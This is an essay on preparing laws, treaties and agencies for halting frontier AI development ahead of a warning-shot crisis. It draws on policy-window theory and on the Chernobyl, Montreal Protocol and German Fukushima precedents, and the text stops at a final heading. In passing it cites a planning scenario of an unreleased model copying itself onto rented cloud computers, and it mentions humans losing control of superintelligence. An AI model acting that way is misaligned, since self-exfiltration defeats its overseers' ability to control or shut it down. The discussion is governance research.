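# Preparing a halt to AI development before a crisis makes one politically possible

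## The case for preparing a halt before a crisis

Supporters of preparing a halt in advance want governments to be able to stop the work that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. They doubt that governments will want to stop it until something goes badly wrong, and they expect that willingness to fade soon afterwards. So they propose writing the laws and treaties, and building the agencies and inspection systems, while hardly anyone in power is asking for them.

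A *halt* is a stop on AI development by one state or by many. A *moratorium* is a legal stop on any activity, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Supporters are waiting for a *warning shot*, an AI incident short of irreversible catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable to the public or to officials. For most of them, that danger is people losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

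The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wants states to first build what it calls an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, and to carry out the halt later. A plainer name for these means is *halt capacity*. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will for an agreement to stop does not exist yet, but asked for the option anyway, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), lists open questions about warning shots: which events would convince which officials, what cheap steps could prepare the world, and what can be learned from past shocks about how alarm turns into useful change.

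Other supporters focus more on preparing legislation. In April 2026 a university student, writing for The Progressive, asked for "prepared legislation on the shelf" and for legal authority, established beforehand, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. The Substack writer gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, thinks that good proposals mostly exist already, but that advocates lack the standing with congressional staff to get them read in time.

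Outsiders can make some of these preparations more easily than others. They can write a *ready-made proposal*, meaning a bill, treaty text or plan finished before the event that makes it politically possible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have published a treaty text of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Verification*, meaning how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, is much harder to supply from outside. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that forbids training runs above a certain amount of computing. To enforce the limit, states would have to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory, which no think tank can do. Part of the preparation therefore needs some political will well before a crisis.

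Somebody also has to decide who acts first. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can work out today who would notice the copying, which agency would take charge, and which law would let that agency order a shutdown.

In political science, a *policy window* is a short period in which a government is able and willing to adopt a change that it would normally reject or ignore. Barnett's title instead uses "window" to mean the years in which a halt remains feasible at all. A halt becomes less feasible as chips spread and training methods improve. Estimates of the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold. Preparing a halt in advance works only if the policy window opens while a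 halt is still feasible.

### Why proposals wait for events

The theory behind the strategy dates from 1984, when the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why a few ideas reach the top of the political agenda while most never get a hearing. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, rather than in an orderly sequence where politicians spot a problem, civil servants work out the options, and the politicians pick the best one. Attention shifts abruptly from problem to problem. Meanwhile, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals, often for years and often with some other problem in mind. Political conditions change with elections, interest groups and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when, at the same time, officials are worried about a problem, a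 workable proposal exists, and the people in power have a motive to adopt it. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity, and most such windows close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon also argues that a proposal must circulate for a long time before it counts as workable. Researchers, officials and lobbyists revise it until it is feasible, specialists can accept its values, its cost is tolerable, and the public and elected politicians are likely to go along with it. A treaty text that only a small circle has read is not ready by this standard, even if it is well drafted.

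The theory's weakness is that it fits almost anything. Researchers seriously applied it 311 times between 2000 and 2014, yet Cairney and Zahariadis still ask whether anyone can turn such a flexible metaphor into something measurable. The theory explains windows well after they open but gives no way to predict them.

Windows often open because of a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible, harmful event that moves a problem to the top of the political agenda. Kingdon coined the term, and Thomas Birkland made it precise enough to study. His *After Disaster* compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021) restates the definition. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, to a definable place or community. The public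 and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw.

An AI incident could easily fail to meet part of that definition. A company may find a dangerous failure in its own systems and disclose it weeks later, and the harm may be spread thinly over many countries.

Public attention to a problem fades after the initial alarm. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in 1972, using the environment as his example, and called it the issue-attention cycle. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists its five stages. First, a problem exists but the public hasn't noticed it. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and becomes euphorically confident that something can be done. Third, people realise what significant progress would cost. Fourth,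 interest gradually declines. Fifth, the issue passes into a "post-problem" state.

Downs relied on impressions, so Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in the *United States Government Manual*. They coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, but activity did not return to its earlier level afterwards. In five areas, including defence and transport, it averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

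Organisations, then, tend to outlive the public interest that created them. This helps anyone who hopes to turn a few weeks of alarm into a lasting agency. It also makes *lock-in* possible, where an emergency law or institution survives after the reasons for it have gone or its faults have come to light. Legislators who worry about lock-in can add a *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

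The economist Milton Friedman made much the same observation in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He advised thinkers who are out of favour to keep alternatives alive until the politically impossible becomes inevitable, which is what the supporters of a halt are trying to do. His account is weak evidence that this works, because he was looking back on a programme that had just won elections. Plenty of other ideas must have been available through one crisis after another without anybody adopting them.

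### How long a window lasts

Search and news data give the shortest estimates. According to Axios' *The mass shooting news cycle is still short-lived* (2019), Google searches about most American mass shootings stayed above 5 on a scale of 100 for only two or three weeks. The exception was the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, for which searches were above 5 for ten weeks, not all consecutive. The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence, found a similar pattern in news coverage. On average, stories related to gun control peaked at about 2 percent of all articles and returned to near their usual level after about two weeks. After the Parkland school shooting, they reached 4 percent and stayed above 2 percent for nearly three weeks.

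Legislatures can keep working on a subject for months or years after a crisis. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examined 20,409 state gun bills from 1990 to 2014 and compared states that had suffered a mass shooting with states that had not. In the year after a shooting, legislators introduced 15 percent more gun bills, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Congress can take longer. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. gabsherm traces a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the SolarWinds hack, a breach of widely used business software that came to light in 2020.

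Public support can fade over the same period. Heerma van Voss (2023), in *The Prevention Cycle*, cites surveys from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In 2006, 30 percent of residents put flood prevention among the two main priorities for rebuilding. In 2008, only 2 percent of voters ranked preventive measures as their top concern. The questions differed, so support probably fell less than these figures suggest.

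This evidence suggests that the public pays close attention for some weeks, while legislators may keep working for a year or two. None of these figures measures willingness to adopt something as drastic as a halt. Guns are also an awkward comparison, because Americans had firm and opposed views about them long before each shooting, and views on AI are newer. Still, the difference between weeks and years affects what needs preparing. An official who must issue an emergency order within days has no time to design it, while a committee with eighteen months to write a statute has a fair amount of time.

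### The argument in five premises

The case for preparing in advance rests on five claims.

1. A window will open. AI systems are gaining abilities quickly, so supporters expect incidents serious enough to frighten officials, and legislators did react to one in July 2026 that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The objection is that disasters often change nothing: Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, cite a study of 85 countries in which the frequency and severity of natural hazards generally bore no relation to improvements in disaster policy.

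2. The window will be short. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) contains the same warning, that "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", although its writers had in mind a window that was already open, with no disaster behind it. The objection is that the slower kind of lawmaking, as after SolarWinds, leaves time to draft once the event has happened.

3. Legislators take what is ready. In a research summary from LSE, the London School of Economics, the demand for immediate action after a disaster pushes policymakers towards plans and resources that they can activate at once. gabsherm adds the bank rescue of 2008, which Congress passed within days and which grew out of a three-page Treasury draft written months earlier. The objection is that the party in power decides which ready proposal to take: Luca and colleagues found that Republican-controlled legislatures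 passed about twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting, and found no significant effect on laws tightening them.

4. Good drafts and institutions take longer to make than the window lasts. Mengesha and colleagues tested government capabilities against a range of AI crises and judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not field the capability in time without preparing it first. The objection is that a plan made for one crisis may not fit the next: influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans for it did not anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19.

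5. Preparing now does more good than harm. Barnett argues that the early measures cost relatively little and keep a choice open even for governments that see no need for a halt today. The objection is that powers drafted for an emergency can outlast it or serve other ends, and the surveillance proposals that went into the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11, 2001 were ready-made as well.

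The support for these claims is uneven. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, all from the research team, which treats the results as tentative. The pilot found that some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap would undermine the whole response. If this holds up, having good bills ready will achieve little without the agencies to carry them out.

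The examples behind the claim about legislators are flawed in a different way, because they include only cases in which something passed. gabsherm also concedes that in each case the text came through relationships inside government. An advocacy group may have a draft as ready as a Treasury official's, but it does not start with the same relationships.

### What the dispute turns on

A simple formula, offered purely as an illustration, puts the premises together:

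net value = p[(q₁ − q₀)B − (r₁ − r₀)H] − C

Here p is the probability that a window opens. If one does, an adequate measure passes with probability q, and a harmful measure passes and locks in with probability r. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark a probability with and without preparation, respectively. B is the benefit of the adequate measure, H is the harm from the harmful one, and C is the cost of preparing, whether or not a window opens.

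As an example with invented numbers, let p = 0.3, B = 100, H = 40 and C = 1, and suppose preparation raises q from 0.1 to 0.3 and r from 0.2 to 0.25. In an open window, the expected gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the added harm is 0.05 × 40 = 2, which leaves 18. Multiplying by p gives 5.4, and subtracting C gives 4.4, so preparation is well worth it. If p is instead 0.03, the result is 0.03 × 18 − 1 = −0.46, a small loss. Preparation breaks even when p is 1/18, or about 5.6 percent.

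People who agree about p can still disagree about whether to prepare a halt. Someone who thinks a halt would prevent human extinction will put B far above 100. With B = 1,000, the net value is 4.94 even for the unlikely window. Someone who fears a permanent system of state control over computing will raise H instead. With H = 400 and B at 100, the added harm cancels the whole gain, and the net value is −1 even when p is 0.3.

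Historical cases of prepared and unprepared governments, and of emergency measures that stayed in place, can help us estimate q and r. They are much less useful for estimating B, which depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and, if Barnett is right, on how late the window opens. The rise in q from 0.1 to 0.3 deserves particular suspicion because it accounts for nearly all of the gain and nobody has measured anything like it for AI.

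The formula also treats p as fixed, but Kingdon's account gives a reason to doubt that. Officials may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution exists. If so, a credible draft makes a window somewhat more likely to open, and the calculation above undervalues the draft.

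## Treaties after Chernobyl and the ozone hole

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material drifted over much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties and opened them for signature. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to warn others of an accident that could harm them. The Assistance Convention sets out how states request and provide help in a nuclear emergency.

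People who expect an AI warning shot to produce a treaty often cite Chernobyl. The two conventions on nuclear accidents that followed it in 1986 are a good example of prepared text being adopted quickly, but neither required states to close reactors. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a closer parallel to a halt because it led states to give up nearly all use of the chemicals it covers.

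### The guidelines behind the 1986 conventions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes and inspects the civilian use of nuclear energy, had been working on emergency assistance for more than twenty years. It signed an agreement with four Nordic states in 1963. Its members then drafted a wider agreement but gave it up as unattainable. In 1967, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, the agency instead circulated model texts that neighbouring states could adapt.

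Interest revived in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The United States made a proposal in 1981 and joined the Netherlands and Sweden in asking the agency to convene governments to write a convention. The members expected a long negotiation. As the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) recounts, they decided to write advisory guidelines first, which negotiators might later use for a binding treaty. Groups of experts wrote the guidelines. The IAEA published those on assistance in January 1984 and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which deal with warning other states, a year later.

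This is very nearly what supporters of an AI halt want to do with their own drafts.

Much of the 1984 text reappears in the Assistance Convention. In the guidelines, the IAEA recommended that the state requesting help keep overall control of the operation on its territory, while the helpers name a person to direct their own team. Article 3 of the convention has the same arrangement. Both documents also cover contact points, confidential information, costs, liability, immunities for foreign staff, ending the assistance, and arbitration. The negotiators changed some terms. Under the guidelines, the requesting state should pay the helpers' costs unless the two sides agree otherwise, whereas under the convention, helpers may work for free and should consider the needs of developing countries.

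After the accident, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, flew to Moscow in early May and was the first foreigner to inspect the site, which he viewed from the air. On 21 May the agency's board decided to convene government experts. They met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts by consensus. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* calls this a speed record for an intergovernmental agreement.

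The agency contributed much more than the guidelines. Its staff wrote the working drafts, which Australia's expert called "invaluable", and included both treaty lawyers and reactor specialists. Rival governments were also already members. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) lists experts from 62 states at the meeting, among them the United States and the Soviet Union, both German states, both Koreas, and Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. Without such a forum, governments would first have had to agree on who should invite whom. The Soviet Union had just caused the disaster and might well have refused to attend a conference called by its rivals.

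At the closing session, the American expert said that governments had not been ready to adopt such conventions until the previous few months, despite the 1981 proposal and both sets of guidelines. This is strong evidence for one premise of the strategy, since the text already existed and only the accident made governments want it. Austria's expert was less pleased, saying that turning the guidelines into conventions had taken considerable political will and that the compromise was still at "a comparatively low level".

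### What the conventions left out

Several governments wanted states to report every kind of nuclear accident, including accidents with weapons. Until the day before the meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any such clause. The compromise was an article under which states "may" report other accidents. India's expert accepted it but complained of "congenital defects".

The threshold for a warning was also vague. A state must warn others when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state that had the accident makes the initial judgment about whether the release meets that test. The Dutch, Swiss, Portuguese and Canadian experts all objected that the wording was unclear and asked for something firmer, but did not get it. Argentina's expert regretted that the convention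 did not reflect all of the 1985 guidelines, in particular the chapters on which events to report and on joint planning. A clause that would have had affected states share their own radiation measurements was also dropped.

A government that wants to hide an accident could exploit these gaps, but the conventions do roughly what their drafters intended. The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986 because it needed the consent of only three states. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Brazil made the first request for help under the Assistance Convention in 1987.

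Neither convention covers whether a state may build or run a dangerous reactor. The conference that adopted them also declared that nuclear energy would remain an important source of energy and that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants. Three years after the accident, 17 or 18 reactors of the Chernobyl design were still operating in the Soviet Union.

A treaty on reactor safety took much longer. Specialists had suggested one since the 1960s, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international safety regime less than three weeks after the explosion. Governments took up the idea in detail only in 1991 and adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. While negotiating, they narrowed its scope from the whole nuclear industry to civilian power plants on land. Its drafters coined the term "incentive convention" to describe it. Every three years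 each party reports on its own safety measures and the others question it, but there is no penalty for falling short. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA report that this process worked better than sceptics had expected, with more delegates attending and many states publishing their reports.

After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree on treaties about warning and assistance, but eight years to agree on one about reactor safety. The better explanation for the difference is that they were less willing to accept obligations on safety. A duty to warn and help requires almost nothing of a government until there is an accident, while binding safety standards would have let foreigners interfere every day with how a country builds and runs its plants. A supporter of preparation might point out that a draft existed only for warning and assistance, but the IAEA had plenty of material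 on reactor safety too. By April 1986 it had issued five codes of practice and 55 safety guides for nuclear power plants, all voluntary, and negotiators could have begun turning the codes into treaty obligations that summer.

The 1986 conventions show that prepared text can speed up a measure that governments find easy to accept. They provide little evidence about measures that require governments to give up a lot, and a halt to AI development would require them to give up far more than reactor standards would have.

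The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 in Japan supports the same conclusion. It received the top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents, as Chernobyl had. Germany shut some of its reactors within days, but the IAEA's members produced only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to set a stricter objective for plant design. The parties held a conference on it in February 2015 but failed to agree and issued a non-binding declaration, even though the institution, the treaty and a specific text were all available.

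### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere where ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. Their stability lets them last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process, destroying many thousands of ozone molecules.

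The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, although the idea that CFCs destroy ozone was still a hypothesis and nobody had observed a loss of ozone. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began coordinating the science in 1977, and treaty negotiations opened in 1982. They soon deadlocked, with each side wanting the other to copy what it had already done. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community, whose producers had spare capacity, wanted a cap on production capacity.

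The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985, did not settle this dispute. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and share information, and it put no limit on any chemical. But the delegates agreed to keep negotiating and aimed to adopt a protocol on CFCs by 1987.

Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third from its level in earlier decades. No model had predicted this "ozone hole".

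Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to hold their use of five CFCs to 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 percent by 1993 and by half by 1998. It also froze the use of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these substances got ten extra years to comply.

A cut of one half was well short of a phase-out, and scientists already suspected that it was too little. To compensate, the negotiators included a way to tighten the limits, a design now known as "start and strengthen". The parties must review the evidence at least every four years. To cut a listed chemical faster, they first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided (under the 1987 rules) that it represents at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision binds every party, including those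 that voted against it, without new ratification. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which each state is free to reject.

The parties used both procedures in London in June 1990. They agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000 and added other chemicals to the list. They also set up a fund to pay the extra costs of developing countries, which China and India had made a condition of joining. In 1992 they brought the date for CFCs forward to 1996. The world has since phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

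The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged states from staying outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to sign in the hope of taking over the market would therefore have been unable to sell to the largest customers. This solved a problem that any halt to AI development would also face, because each state's restraint achieves less if production moves elsewhere.

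Substitutes also mattered, although retellings often exaggerate how ready they were. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed regulation, but in September 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit. It did not yet have a full range of replacements on sale, but said it could have them in about five years, at a higher price, if regulation created a market for them. Industry invested in alternatives because a limit was coming, and governments found it easier to tighten the limit as the alternatives appeared.

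CFC makers could sell another coolant to the same customers, but a halt to AI development would forbid the improvement that AI companies are selling. Less capable systems, or systems built for narrow tasks, could replace part of the lost value. How much they could replace is hard to say, and it affects how strongly industry would resist.

### Did the ozone hole produce the Protocol?

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, argued in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that the ozone hole did not bring about the Montreal Protocol. He described the Protocol as a precaution that governments agreed to on theoretical grounds, before anyone had proved the damage. The order of events partly supports him. UNEP's scientific work, the Vienna Convention and the decision to negotiate a protocol all came before the May 1985 paper that reported the hole. When governments signed the Protocol in September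 1987, scientists still disagreed about the hole's cause, with some blaming chlorine and others the movement of air or the solar cycle. The negotiators therefore left the hole out of the calculations behind the cuts. An airborne expedition found strong evidence that chlorine was responsible only that month, and its scientists announced their results two weeks after the signing.

The political scientist Karen Litfin disputes this in *Ozone Discourses*. She argues that the hole influenced the talks even though diplomats had agreed to ignore it, because it made the previous decade's warnings believable and made it harder to treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. The change in the American position fits her view. Before the discovery, the United States had asked for a ban on sprays, and by the end of 1986 it was asking for eventual cuts of up to 95 percent. But the government had other reasons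 to change its position. An environmental group had sued to force it to regulate CFCs at home, and American producers preferred a worldwide limit to one that bound only them.

The ozone hole didn't start the negotiations, which were already under way when it was discovered, but nobody can show that a 50 percent cut in CFCs would have passed without it. Its effect on the next step is clearer. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere and linked the Antarctic loss to chlorine. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 countries agreed to a full phase-out.

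The ozone agreement is a more useful precedent than Chernobyl for preparing a halt. Governments adopted a weak agreement on incomplete evidence, included a procedure for strengthening it quickly, and used that procedure when more evidence arrived. The equivalent for AI would be a modest limit that takes effect before any crisis, with a procedure for tightening it. But such a limit would need political support before a crisis, and most supporters of preparation think that support is missing.

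### Five conditions for a treaty

One comparison of past warning shots, written for people who work on AI governance, looks at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19. It concludes that an alarming event is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions already hold:

- A competent institution exists that can bring states together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
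- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
- A solution is available.

The table applies these conditions to the ozone layer and to three nuclear accidents, including Fukushima, which the comparison mentions only briefly.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone layer | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Disputed until after the signing | Yes |
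| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Slight |
| Aligned interests | No | On warning and help only | Yes, after long bargaining | No |
| Available solution | Model texts from 1967 | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Substitutes in development | A treaty open to amendment |
| Binding agreement | None directly | Two in five months | Yes | None |

Harm across borders is the explanation that best fits which crises led to treaties. It also explains why Three Mile Island, which frightened people around the world but released little radiation, led to guidelines rather than a treaty.

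The institution was present every time, so these cases can't show how much difference it made. The account of the summer of 1986 is better evidence because it shows what the agency did and how hard that would have been without it. Having an institution in place clearly isn't enough on its own. The World Health Organization already existed when COVID-19 spread to every country, and its members still took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement.

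A clear cause seems less necessary for a treaty than the comparison suggests. It mattered after Chernobyl, where the fallout could be traced to a Soviet reactor, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol while the cause of the ozone hole was still disputed. Most of them found one theory credible, which was enough for them to take a first step.

The condition that governments' interests align is the least useful for prediction, because it is easy to say afterwards that the governments that signed had aligned interests and those that refused did not. Planners would need a measure they could apply before negotiations, such as whether the largest producers expect to gain or lose from a limit. DuPont's change of position a year before Montreal would have been one such sign.

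The choice of cases limits the comparison further. It used cases that were well documented, distinct, and often cited in discussions of AI governance, and that differed in how much cooperation followed. Including this variation is a strength, because successes alone would have proved nothing. But four main cases cannot separate the effects of five conditions, particularly when the conditions tend to occur together, and choosing cases often cited in AI debates tends to favor famous ones. The comparison also leaves out treaties that came before any disaster, such as those on Antarctica and outer space. It describes its conditions as overlapping and as a rough map rather than a way to make predictions.

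Even a rough comparison with these treaties is discouraging for AI. No international body has both expertise in AI and members who trust it to draft a treaty, as the IAEA had for nuclear power in 1986. Experts might argue for months about whether an incident was caused by the model, the company that deployed it or somebody who misused it. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, each have reasons to fear falling behind. Published drafts of a treaty to halt superintelligence give governments a text to work from, but after Fukushima governments had a text, a competent institution and a clear cause, and they still agreed on nothing binding.

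## Germany's reactor moratorium after Fukushima

Within a week of the Fukushima disaster of 11 March 2011, the German government had the country's seven oldest reactors shut down for three months. A court later found the orders for one plant unlawful. By then the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had passed a law to close every German reactor permanently by the end of 2022. That law survived in court, though parts of it had to be amended. Ministers and officials had improvised the moratorium in a few days, whereas most of the law restored a phase-out that an earlier government had negotiated in 2000.

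### The phase-out that already existed

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens reached that agreement with the power companies, and the Bundestag put it into law in 2002. As the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) explains, the law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity that it could still produce, based on an operating life of 32 years. A reactor had to close when it had used up its allowance rather than on a fixed date, though its owner could transfer the allowance to a newer reactor.

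Angela Merkel's centre-right government loosened this arrangement in late 2010. It wanted to use nuclear power as a "bridging technology" until renewable energy could take over, and gave the reactors extra allowances totalling about 1,804 terawatt-hours, enough to run each one for an average of twelve more years. The extension became law in December 2010, three months before the accident.

### An order in search of a legal basis

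On Monday 14 March, Merkel announced a safety review of all reactors and a three-month moratorium on the extension. Her environment ministry was still working out which law would allow it, according to the report of an inquiry by Hesse's state parliament (Hessischer Landtag, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1*, 2016). The environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, told the inquiry that "moratorium" was a political term and not a legal instrument. Merkel's original plan would have stopped only one reactor, because the others had enough of their 2002 allowances left to run through the three months. By Tuesday the plan had become a safety order against the seven oldest reactors.

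Merkel's chief of staff testified that nobody had seriously considered passing a law, which would have taken at least a few weeks. The ministry relied instead on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a nuclear regulator order an operator to remove a condition that breaches the law or the licence, or that could endanger life, health or property through radiation. The regulator may temporarily stop a reactor for this purpose. Nobody alleged a breach, so the legal basis for the shutdowns depended on showing a danger.

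In *Rechtsfragen zum „Atom-Moratorium“ der Bundesregierung*, Schulze (2011), a lawyer at the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, accepted that a suspicion of danger is enough under section 19(3). But the suspicion has to concern the particular plant, and Schulze doubted that anyone had shown this. The accident had changed nothing at any German reactor, and the regulators had not assessed the seven reactors individually. They picked them by age, without showing that older reactors shared whatever weakness Fukushima had exposed. If the risks were already known, the government was changing how much risk the country would accept, a decision that belongs to the legislature. Schulze also pointed out that a reactor still needs cooling after it stops, so switching it off would not remove the danger that Fukushima had revealed.

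The federal ministry official who proposed using section 19(3) testified that nobody knew in mid-March what had gone wrong in Japan, and that the standard methods for calculating earthquake resistance might have been faulty. This is a reasonable argument for a short stop, but section 19(3) was a poor fit because the doubt applied to reactors in general.

An AI regulator could easily run into the same problem. A dangerous failure at one company does not prove that another company's systems are dangerous, so a regulator's power to act against unsafe systems may not allow it to stop a whole industry.

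### The missing hearing

In Germany the states supervise reactors on behalf of the federal government. On 16 March the federal ministry sent the states its wording for the shutdown orders. Two days later Hesse ordered the power company RWE to stop one reactor at its Biblis plant and not to restart the other, which was down for maintenance.

Hesse would normally have had to let RWE comment before issuing the orders. The head of the responsible department told Hesse's state parliament that he had offered to send RWE the federal letter at once, but that the state environment minister's office had told him not to because the order was urgent. The minister testified that her officials had advised her that a hearing was unnecessary because RWE already knew what was coming. On the evening before the orders went out, the state's justice ministry warned in a memo that their grounds looked weak and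 that it was probably not enough for RWE to have learned of the plan through the media. The memo added that the state could still hold the hearing later, but the state never did. The environment ministry adopted only the memo's correction to the notice explaining how to appeal.

RWE sued on 1 April 2011. On 27 February 2013 the Hessian administrative court ruled the orders unlawful on two grounds, each sufficient by itself. The first was that the state had failed to hear RWE properly. The second was that the orders were wrong in substance, because the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, the ministry had not used its discretion properly, and the stop was disproportionate. The Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's appeal that December based on the missing hearing alone, so it never decided whether section 19(3) could have supported a moratorium.

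In August 2014 RWE sued Hesse and the federal government for about €235 million in damages. Courts in Bonn and Hanover rejected similar claims by the power companies EnBW and E.ON in 2016, partly because neither company had challenged the orders in 2011.

It was also unclear who would pay if RWE won. The federal government had made a political promise to cover the states, but had never issued a formal instruction. In *Moratorium für Atomkraftwerk Biblis vom März 2011 war rechtswidrig*, Dorn (2013), a Green member of the state parliament, asked whether Hesse had sought an instruction that would protect it from claims, rather than a mere "request". The inquiry's main report put the responsibility on the federal government. The parties then governing Hesse held the majority on the committee, and opposition members filed dissenting reports.

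### The law of summer 2011

The federal cabinet approved the permanent law on 6 June, and the Bundestag passed it on 30 June. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011) records 513 votes in favour, 79 against and 8 abstentions. The Social Democrats and Greens voted with the government, as DW's *Phaseout confirmed* (2011) reported, and only the Left party opposed the bill.

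Much of the new law's text was already in the Atomic Energy Act, which listed each reactor's allowance in an appendix, with the 2002 amounts in one column and the 2010 additions in another. The new law deleted the additions and kept the 2002 amounts. In a motion from the day of the vote, the Greens called this a return to the earlier agreement between the red-green government and the industry (Keul, 2011). The new provisions were the immediate closure of eight of the 17 reactors (the seven oldest, plus one at Krümmel that was already offline) and fixed closing dates for the other nine.

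The German proposal was about as ready for adoption as a proposal can be. It had already been law, the power companies had helped to negotiate it, and the opposition parties whose votes the government wanted had written it. No AI proposal has a comparable history, so the speed of the German law is weak evidence of how fast a legislature would adopt a treaty text or bill from a think tank.

The Bundestag later took only 24 days to pass a law to phase out nuclear power, along with seven related bills, which casts doubt on the claim that legislation would have been too slow in March. If somebody had already drafted a one-page bill authorising a three-month stop, the Bundestag might have passed it within a week or two. The Left party's parliamentary group criticised the pace, complaining in its briefing *Informationen zum Gesetzespaket „Atomausstieg & Energiewende“* (2011) that the government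 had accelerated nothing except the passage of the bills.

### What the companies were owed

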